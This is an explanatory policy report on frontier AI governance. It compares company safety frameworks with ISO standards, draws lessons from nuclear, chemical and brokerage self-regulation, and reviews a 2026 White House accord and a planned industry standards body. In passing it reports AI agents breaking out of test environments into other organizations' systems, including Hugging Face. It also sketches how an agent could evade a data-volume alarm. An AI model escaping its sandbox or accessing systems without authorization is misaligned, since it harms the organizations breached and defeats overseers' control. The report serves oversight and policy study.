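Negotiating a standard takes time, but it makes the standard harder for one company to weaken. A developer that finds its own framework inconvenient can change it without asking competitors, and several have done so. To change an ISO standard, it would have to convince experts from many countries and organizations. It could still stop following the standard unless a contract or law required compliance.

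### What the Oxford comparison found

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards include ISO 31000, which applies to any organization; ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI; and a standard for medical devices.

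| Question | Company frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Usually a fixed list, such as biological weapons and hacking | Any that a systematic search identifies |
| When is a risk too high? | When a model reaches a described ability | When it exceeds criteria based on likelihood and severity |
| How should a company analyze risk? | Mainly by testing the model | By combining several methods |
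| Who is responsible? | Varies, from one officer to a committee | Top management, with separate oversight |
| Do they cover outside testing? | Some do | Rarely |
| Do they cover reporting serious incidents? | Some do | Not explicitly in the general standards |

The most important difference is what a company does with its test results. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often don't explain why the company chose a capability threshold or how reaching it relates to the likelihood and severity of harm.

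Suppose 50 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year rises from about 5% to 22%. A company that followed the standards' approach would estimate those chances and the damage an attack could do, then compare the result with a limit it had justified in advance. The calculation would also show how much the company was guessing, because nobody knows how many people will try.

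Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit, and they allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Frontier AI developers have no comparable accident record, so a precise number could give a false impression of certainty.

Frameworks are ahead of the standards in other ways. Anthropic and Microsoft, for instance, use early signs of a dangerous ability to decide when a model needs deeper testing, a practice the general standards rarely mention. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine such practices with the more systematic approach of existing standards.

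The comparison has limits as evidence. It covers what documents from 2025 and earlier required, not whether companies that follow standards have fewer accidents. Several of the 23 contributors also work for organizations that promote or develop standards. But their criticism of frameworks is similar to that of Stelling and colleagues, who found that companies' risk analysis was weak.

### Standards for a fast-moving technology

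Existing standards are often too abstract to give frontier developers specific guidance. ISO 31000 calls for risk analysis but does not prescribe a method. The related standard ISO 31010 describes many techniques in detail, but researchers have done little to find out which work for frontier AI. Two developers could both follow ISO 31000 and run tests of very different quality.

More specific standards would go out of date sooner. A typical ISO standard takes three years to write. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone keeps doubling every few months, say every four, it will grow about 500-fold in that time. Even a well-funded institute has trouble keeping its tests hard enough. In December 2026, two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest hacking exercise in its first round (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). A formal standard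 that relied on that exercise would already need replacing.

AISI hopes its priority list will feed into formal standards, but the best early candidates are rules about how a company makes decisions, such as who is responsible for a risk, who checks their work, and whether the company reassesses the danger after adding safeguards. These rules change less as models improve. Stelling and colleagues also found that governance had the widest gap between typical frameworks and the best existing provisions, so developers could benefit from such standards before anyone agrees on how to measure a dangerous ability.

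## What nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking show about self-regulation

Standards can specify who inside a company is responsible for a risk, but someone still has to check that companies follow them. Some industries give this job to a self-regulatory body, an organization they run or fund that sets rules for its members and may inspect or punish them. American nuclear operators created one that inspects them closely, while chemical companies created one that relied for years on members' own assessments. The law requires stockbrokers to join theirs, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken as the model for their planned Standards Authority.

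### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter federal ones. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants.)

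INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Their dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating full reviews by 18 to 25 people with visits by smaller teams. Inspectors look at maintenance, training and management, and watch crews handle simulated emergencies. Between visits, INPO staff monitor data from every plant for signs of decline.

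Many of the inspectors work for other nuclear companies. Some join INPO for 18 to 24 months, and others help with a single visit. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These inspectors bring current experience and take home ideas from the plants they visit, which helps spread good practice.

INPO gives each plant a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5. As of 2011, its president revealed the scores once a year to the heads of all the member companies, in a private room with no one else present. A chief executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why at that meeting. A score of 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. This system could greatly increase the attention executives paid to their nuclear plants. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew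 what was going on at the company's two nuclear units, but was less sure about two of its coal units.

If a company does not fix its problems, INPO's chief executive can take them up with the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Suspension could be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. The insurer also charges less to plants with better INPO scores. In 2011 it could see the scores only at INPO's office, but INPO now gives it copies of the evaluation reports.

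The NRC backs INPO with the power to shut a plant down. If INPO finds that a plant is breaking federal rules and its owner has not reported this, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports, and other companies learned that INPO could end executives' careers.

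### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's record has improved greatly since 1979. According to INPO, the median plant was able to produce more than 93% of its maximum output at the end of 2024, and worker accidents and radiation doses were near record lows. But emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says a goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level is proving difficult to meet.

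It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with similar non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO executive Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the companies' own teams.

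The absence of another major accident is weaker evidence that INPO made reactors safer than it seems. Suppose INPO cut each reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. 100 reactors would then have a 74% chance of running for 30 years without one. Without INPO, they would still have a 41% chance, so a clean record would not be surprising even in an industry with three times the risk.

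INPO has missed serious problems, too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had failed to catch it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Because INPO's scores are secret, outsiders can't check how well they predict trouble.

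INPO has probably made plants safer, though nobody can say by how much. Peach Bottom is the best evidence, because INPO's criticism there had traceable consequences. INPO also has an advantage that a body for AI might lack, because nuclear companies save money by preventing shutdowns and so have less reason to free-ride. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), Place put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities usually gets no comparable reward.

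New companies may weaken the system. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully while the NRC's plans for small reactors were unclear. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong.

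### Chemicals: a code without enforcement

The 1984 disaster in Bhopal was the chemical industry's turning point. In the United States, favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the Responsible Care program a condition of membership. Canadian companies had developed the program a few years earlier.

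*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes more than 100 management practices that members had to adopt. To track their progress, the association relied on annual self-assessments signed by each company's chief executive. The codes required activities but set no targets for the results, so a company could meet a requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper.

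The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes, partly because competition law limits how far companies can punish a competitor for ignoring a joint agreement. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The government regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes.

It did, however, collect the data that made an independent assessment possible. US factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant based on its size and type of product.

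Suppose a member's plant emits 120 units of pollution when similar plants usually emit 100. A few years later, the member's plant emits 110 and similar plants usually emit 80. The member's plant has become cleaner, but the gap between it and similar plants has grown from 20 units to 30.

King and Lenox found that companies in the program polluted more than similar companies when it began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade. Its progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than before.

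King and Lenox found no sign of the benefit Responsible Care promised, but their results do not prove that it made companies worse. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on the fairly few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully.

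Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found a less favorable result using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After adjusting for companies' choice to join or not, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program.

Membership may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for the same period range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while its neighbors bear much of the harm from pollution. If so, a weak program may help companies do what already benefits them but not get them to protect others.

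### Adding outside certification

By the early 2000s, the association itself had doubts about Responsible Care. Quality Digest reported that progress had leveled off in some areas and that critics wanted independent oversight. The law had also come to require most of what the program covered. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25% did. After an intense debate among members, the association required each of them to get certified by an outside auditor, starting in 2005.

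Two studies suggest that requiring third-party certification made little difference on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how accidents changed at members' and non-members' plants after the requirement began. It found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data from 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions.

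Certification may still have helped some companies, and an effect could be too small for these methods to detect. But confirming that a company has a management system does not necessarily show that the system works. AI auditors could make the same mistake if they checked that a developer had a testing procedure without checking whether its tests were any good.

The industry's own figures are more encouraging. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) shows a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious category of leaks, fires and similar events at members' plants. But it does not compare members with other companies, so it can't show whether the program caused the fall.

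### Stockbroking: membership by law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much more power over its members. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to police the markets, but thousands of brokers traded outside the stock exchanges and were difficult for a small agency to supervise. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate them under the SEC's supervision. One of these, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

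Almost any firm that buys and sells securities for the public must belong to FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms. It examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. It also searches trading records by computer for suspicious patterns, follows up on customers' complaints, and requires firms to report certain misconduct. Brokers must pass exams and register, and anyone can look up their disciplinary records online.

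FINRA can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, or expel it, and it can ban individuals from the industry. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation for outages and misleading information, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed.

The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals against its punishments and can limit its powers. Members can therefore challenge an unfair decision, and FINRA cannot relax a rule just because its members want it to.

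FINRA's overall effect on fraud is hard to measure because nearly every broker is a member, so there is no good comparison group. Its punishments show that it acts, but not how much misconduct it prevents or misses. Some of its failures are well documented.

The clearest case of an industry protecting itself involved NASD, FINRA's predecessor. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially wide, which cost investors money. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to investigate properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD had to separate regulation from running the market and spend more on enforcement. FINRA's board now has more public members than industry members.

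FINRA also missed the fraud of Allen Stanford, whose companies sold billions of dollars of bogus certificates of deposit. Its own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings years earlier. Staff had not pursued them far enough, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell under FINRA's authority. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a FINRA member, but he ran his huge fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not oversee. The SEC missed that fraud too, despite repeated tips. If a self-regulator's rules covered only models for sale, AI developers could similarly keep their riskiest work outside its authority.

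FINRA's power to expel members has also been challenged in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought FINRA, a private body, was probably exercising government power without enough supervision. An AI body with similar powers would need a government agency that could review its decisions quickly.

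### Testing the conditions against AI

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Stockbroking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 22 members | About 160 members in 1996, and many more firms outside | More than 3,000 members | A few leaders, with others close behind |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Weaker | Likely, but untested |
| Agreed measures of safety | Shutdowns, radiation doses and inspection scores | Emissions data, but no targets in the codes | Detailed rules and trading records | Few |
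| Credible sanctions | Peer pressure, insurance and suspension | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Fines, bans and expulsion | Weak |
| State able to step in | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforce the law, not the codes | The SEC supervises FINRA | Limited |

Three cases cannot prove that these conditions produce success, since the industries differ in many other ways. But Andrew King, who also studied Responsible Care, reached similar conclusions from a wider range of programs. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programs discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. They also tend to have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The disappointing results of chemical certification suggest that impartial checks do little by themselves.

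**Few firms.** INPO's private meeting works because the head of every nuclear operator can attend, and the group is small enough that no one goes unnoticed. The heads of the leading AI developers could also fit in one room, though those from China and elsewhere would probably not be there. FINRA shows that a self-regulator can handle thousands of firms if the law makes them join. A voluntary AI body would have the same problem with startups as INPO, but on a larger scale, because a newcomer can catch up with the leading developers much faster than anyone can build a reactor.

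Companies that share a reputation may protect it without becoming safer. King and Lenox note that a chemical trade association can protect its members by improving public perception of pollution instead of reducing the pollution. To avoid this, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wanted any safety body for oil drilling to be separate from the industry's lobby group. INPO does not promote nuclear power to the public or lawmakers, and an AI safety body should accept the same restriction.

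Competition also works against shared reputation more strongly in AI than it did in nuclear power. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies when INPO was being set up, so an operator lost little by helping another. But AI developers are in what Trout calls an "(existential) race for market share." A developer that lent its best engineers to inspect a rival for 18 months would lose their valuable work on its own projects, and both companies would worry about trade secrets.

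AI falls furthest short on **agreed measures of safety**. Nuclear inspectors cannot wait for meltdowns, so they count smaller failures that happen often enough to show a trend. AI has no equivalent set of measures that experts trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. INPO's members have far less control over their outside assessments.

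An AI body could start with things that are easier to count, such as how often agents break out of test environments, how long developers take to fix known weaknesses, and how many models their staff use before safety tests are complete. Inspectors would have to check the records themselves instead of relying on developers' own counts.

**Credible sanctions.** Responsible Care had a severe penalty on paper, but members had little reason to expect the association to use it. INPO rarely needs to suspend anyone, because a bad score already costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive. An AI body could get similar leverage if insurers, large customers or the government refused to deal with developers that it had suspended. Fines on FINRA's scale would not be enough, since $70 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing power. A leading developer might pay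 the fine and keep the advantage it gained by cutting corners.

**A state able to step in.** Governments have some power over AI developers. California, for example, can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. But no US federal agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors. If a developer ignored a voluntary body's warning about a dangerous model, the body would have no equivalent of the NRC to report it to.

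Governments also have to use the powers they keep. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary program that left large investment banks to assess many of their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed," after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices. An AI agency that left all inspections to industry could likewise lose the expertise it would need to recognize a bad inspection. It could keep that expertise by sending its own staff on some of the industry body's inspections and repeating a sample of the tests.

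## The White House accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

American AI companies moved toward self-regulation in autumn 2026. Six of them signed the White House accord, a short list of voluntary commitments, and three of the six are reportedly setting up an industry body to write safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organizations' systems. The disclosures put pressure on the administration shortly before the midterm elections. In a September poll cited in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

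### Four layers of controls

President Trump and the companies signed the accord on September 29. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, while Nvidia and xAI signed without being members.

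The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each signatory then commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their designers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
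2. **An internal team.** It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

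The first layer covers training, so it applies to models that the public cannot yet use.

The second layer depends on whether executives listen to the internal team. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The accord requires companies to "empower" the internal team, but the text of the second layer does not give the team the right to stop a test or a release.

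The third layer has a different weakness, because an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" compares them with the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off when an AI agent sends more than 10 gigabytes of data out of a test environment. If it does, the auditor can report that the alarm works, even though an agent could break into another company's network while sending far less. Outside certification of American chemical companies had a similar problem.

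None of the four layers requires a company to report incidents to the government or the public, or to hold back a model that fails a test. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually fill some of these gaps.

### What "morally binding" means

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) pointed out that it is not legally binding and does not name any auditors. A company that ignored it would break only a public promise to the president. Duball reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce the commitments.

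Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might serve on it or what powers it would have. He expected law enforcement and intelligence agencies, including the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, to deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead their customers.

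The accord still improves on the unmonitored commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, because it requires each company to bring in an outsider and report the results to its directors.

### The first deadlines

The accord contained no dates, but on December 3, representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on five deadlines. The first two columns of this table follow the list in Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. The third is an assessment of how easily outsiders could check each one.

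| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's identity, if the company discloses it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
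| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company announces it |

Only the last commitment concerns who will judge compliance, and it gives the job to each company's own directors. Even this commitment is tentative, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

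The task force could pressure a company that misses a date. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and one of its vice chairs is FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who has questioned AI companies' motives for seeking regulation. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so it gives officials no right to inspect a company or fine it for falling short.

No deadline applies to the audit itself, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined any models. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but in the December statement the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models directly. Reviewing paperwork would require different skills and access from attacking a model.

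The January standards may differ between companies too, since the statement describes them as "internal". If each company sets its own minimum, the accord will lead companies to organize safety work in similar ways but won't hold them to a common level of safety.

Even so, public dates are useful. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord. Experience with the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks supports this, so the six companies will probably meet the deadlines that journalists and investors can easily check. The quality of the standards and audits is much less certain.

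### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a more ambitious idea. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary.

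Hassabis set out the plan in an essay called "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". The industry would fund the body, technical experts would staff it, and the US government would oversee it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). He regarded the cybersecurity risks of the time as an early warning, because later models might have more advanced cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

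The White House reportedly considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (Stan, 2026). It stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, according to a fuller account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). Both explanations could be true. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

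On September 24, five days before the accord, The Information reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and its name was still tentative.

Unnamed people familiar with the plan provided these details, which describe it as it stood in late September. The companies' general aim is public. OpenAI has said it wants common standards, and Sam Altman called for national and international ones at the UN Security Council on September 23.

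### What the authority would do

According to 李's account, the authority would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and the organizations they work for

The authority may be able to help most quickly with incident reporting. Members could agree on one definition of an incident and make reporting a condition of membership, which would weaken the incentive to stay silent while rivals report. They would still need a way to catch a company that hid an incident.

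Companies can often interpret voluntary commitments as they like, and the third function addresses this problem. For example, the authority could specify how much effort testers must put into drawing out a model's abilities before a company can say it has tested the model.

Certification could complement the accord, but signatories have to hire auditors by December 31, and the authority may not exist by then. Companies will therefore probably choose their first auditors before anyone has agreed on what qualifies an auditor. The authority might later find it difficult to reject firms that its founders already use.

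The working group has also discussed who might lead the authority. Its list includes Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. The working group had not approached everyone on the list, and some people may no longer be under consideration.

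Barnes and Christiano know the field well, but their positions show how hard it could be to find experts with no ties to the companies or their testers. The authority's rules on testing could affect the work of METR, which evaluates developers' models. The authority could reduce these conflicts by publishing its advisers' interests and keeping advisers out of decisions about their own organizations.

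### Membership, enforcement and overlap

The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but its founders had not settled who could join or on what terms. The first round was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although a model from any of them could be covered if it became capable enough. Because the authority would be voluntary, it could not make a company that had not joined hand over a model, even if it decided the model needed testing.

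Enforcement is just as uncertain. Stan reports that the plan has not set out the authority's powers. Without a law like the one that makes brokers join FINRA, an expelled company could keep training and selling models.

The authority's role in testing also depends on what the government does. CAISI already tests models, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. Some want the authority to add its own tests to CAISI's. Nobody has yet decided how to divide the work.

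Government testing is unsettled. The June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing of AI models but creates a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* explains. The administration has kept both the standard for hacking ability and its voluntary testing framework secret.

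A private authority would struggle to match its own threshold to one that most of its staff cannot see, so a model could count as dangerous under one and acceptable under the other. Repeated tests could also slow releases. If CAISI, the authority and a foreign institute each took two weeks in turn, a developer would wait six weeks. They could test at the same time or share results to shorten the wait, though a second, independent test might catch something the first tester missed.

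### Speed and expertise

Supporters of self-regulation can point to how slowly Congress works. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A private body could revise its rules whenever its members agreed.

Critics can answer that a quick agreement doesn't guarantee quick action. The companies took just over two months after signing the accord to set their first deadlines, and none of those requires a finished audit. A private body that can tighten a standard in a month can also relax it just as fast, and developers have already loosened several of their own safety pledges.

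Supporters also argue that developers understand their models better than anyone else. Trump told reporters it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex systems. But this is a reason to hire experts, which a body under government oversight can also do. Britain's AISI already employs them, and Hassabis's original plan would have combined expert staff with government oversight.

The more persuasive argument for an industry-funded body is that it could pay for far more specialists than CAISI, whose budget is tiny compared with what leading developers spend. The best compromise may be for the industry to fund the body while someone else controls its conclusions, for instance by charging fixed fees that companies cannot cut when they dislike a result.

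### Promises without penalties

The main objection to both plans is that companies can break their promises with little consequence. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has criticized the industry's attempts to police itself. According to 李's account, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem.

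The companies reply that these are first steps. Zuckerberg said of the accord that "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

The free-riding problem suggests that the accord is most at risk where breaking it would be most profitable. A company gains little by refusing to form a team or hire an auditor, because both are cheap for a business of this size and a refusal would be embarrassing. It could gain much more by quietly giving the auditor too little access or by ignoring a finding that would delay an important model.

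The government also has powers outside the accord. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. This shows that officials can stop a developer when they want to. But they use this power unpredictably, so companies cannot easily plan around it, and those that follow the accord may not be treated any better.

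Political ties could also make the government less credible in judging whether companies keep their commitments. The Straits Times reports that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donations do not show that OpenAI would get special treatment, but they make it more important that someone independent of the companies and the White House can check each signatory's compliance.

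### Barriers to smaller and open-weight developers

A safety body run by leading companies could also protect them from competition. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers, who may have little say in its standards.

Cost is one way this could happen. Suppose the required tests, audits and staff cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that spends $100 million. A voluntary standard can also become compulsory in practice if large customers refuse to buy from companies that do not follow it.

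The content of the rules could matter even more. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and switch it off after an incident, but a company that lets people download its model can't do either. Rules based on monitoring and withdrawal would suit the authority's founders, which keep their most capable models closed, and could exclude open-weight developers.

Supporters can reply that the authority would cover only models that reach a dangerous level of ability, which would leave most small developers with nothing to do at first. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders in hacking ability, so their developers would soon reach a fixed threshold. If the authority kept raising the threshold as the leaders improved, it would spare the smaller developers but ignore models whose abilities had once seemed dangerous enough to regulate.

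They can also argue that a rule may have good reason to be harder on open-weight models, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. That is a reasonable point, but competitors should not be its only judges. Huang and Zuckerberg have interests here too. Nvidia sells chips to developers of all sizes, so it would lose business if new rules drove some of them out.

The authority could make its standards fairer by giving smaller and open-weight developers votes, basing fees on revenue, and publishing the evidence for each rule. It could also let developers meet a safety goal in different ways. For example, an open-weight developer might show that its model lacks a dangerous ability even after further training, while a closed developer might rely partly on monitoring. Rules written this way would be easier to defend if an excluded competitor sued under competition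 law.

The accord raises this problem much less because it applies only to the companies that signed it and mostly requires staff, auditors and board meetings. The problem would grow if lawmakers or large customers later required every developer to have the same structure.

### Whether self-regulation delays legislation

Some critics worry that voluntary agreements will make lawmakers feel less urgency. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the accord's launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between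 developers can reduce the risks.

The best evidence of delay is a report that the administration told the three companies to agree on standards before the government did more. If that account is right, public oversight had to wait until the companies agreed, so companies that dislike regulation could postpone it by failing to agree.

It is harder to show that the accord itself has delayed a law, because Congress was already deadlocked when the companies signed and the president already opposed new rules. The break-ins have also led some lawmakers to seek tougher measures. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses the models.

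Supporters can argue that self-regulation prepares the way for better laws, because after a year of audits lawmakers would know which checks found problems and which only produced paperwork. Lawmakers will learn this only if companies publish enough of the results, which the accord does not require. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they set no date or test for doing so. Supporters can therefore keep arguing that the voluntary approach needs more time, while critics argue that it has already failed.

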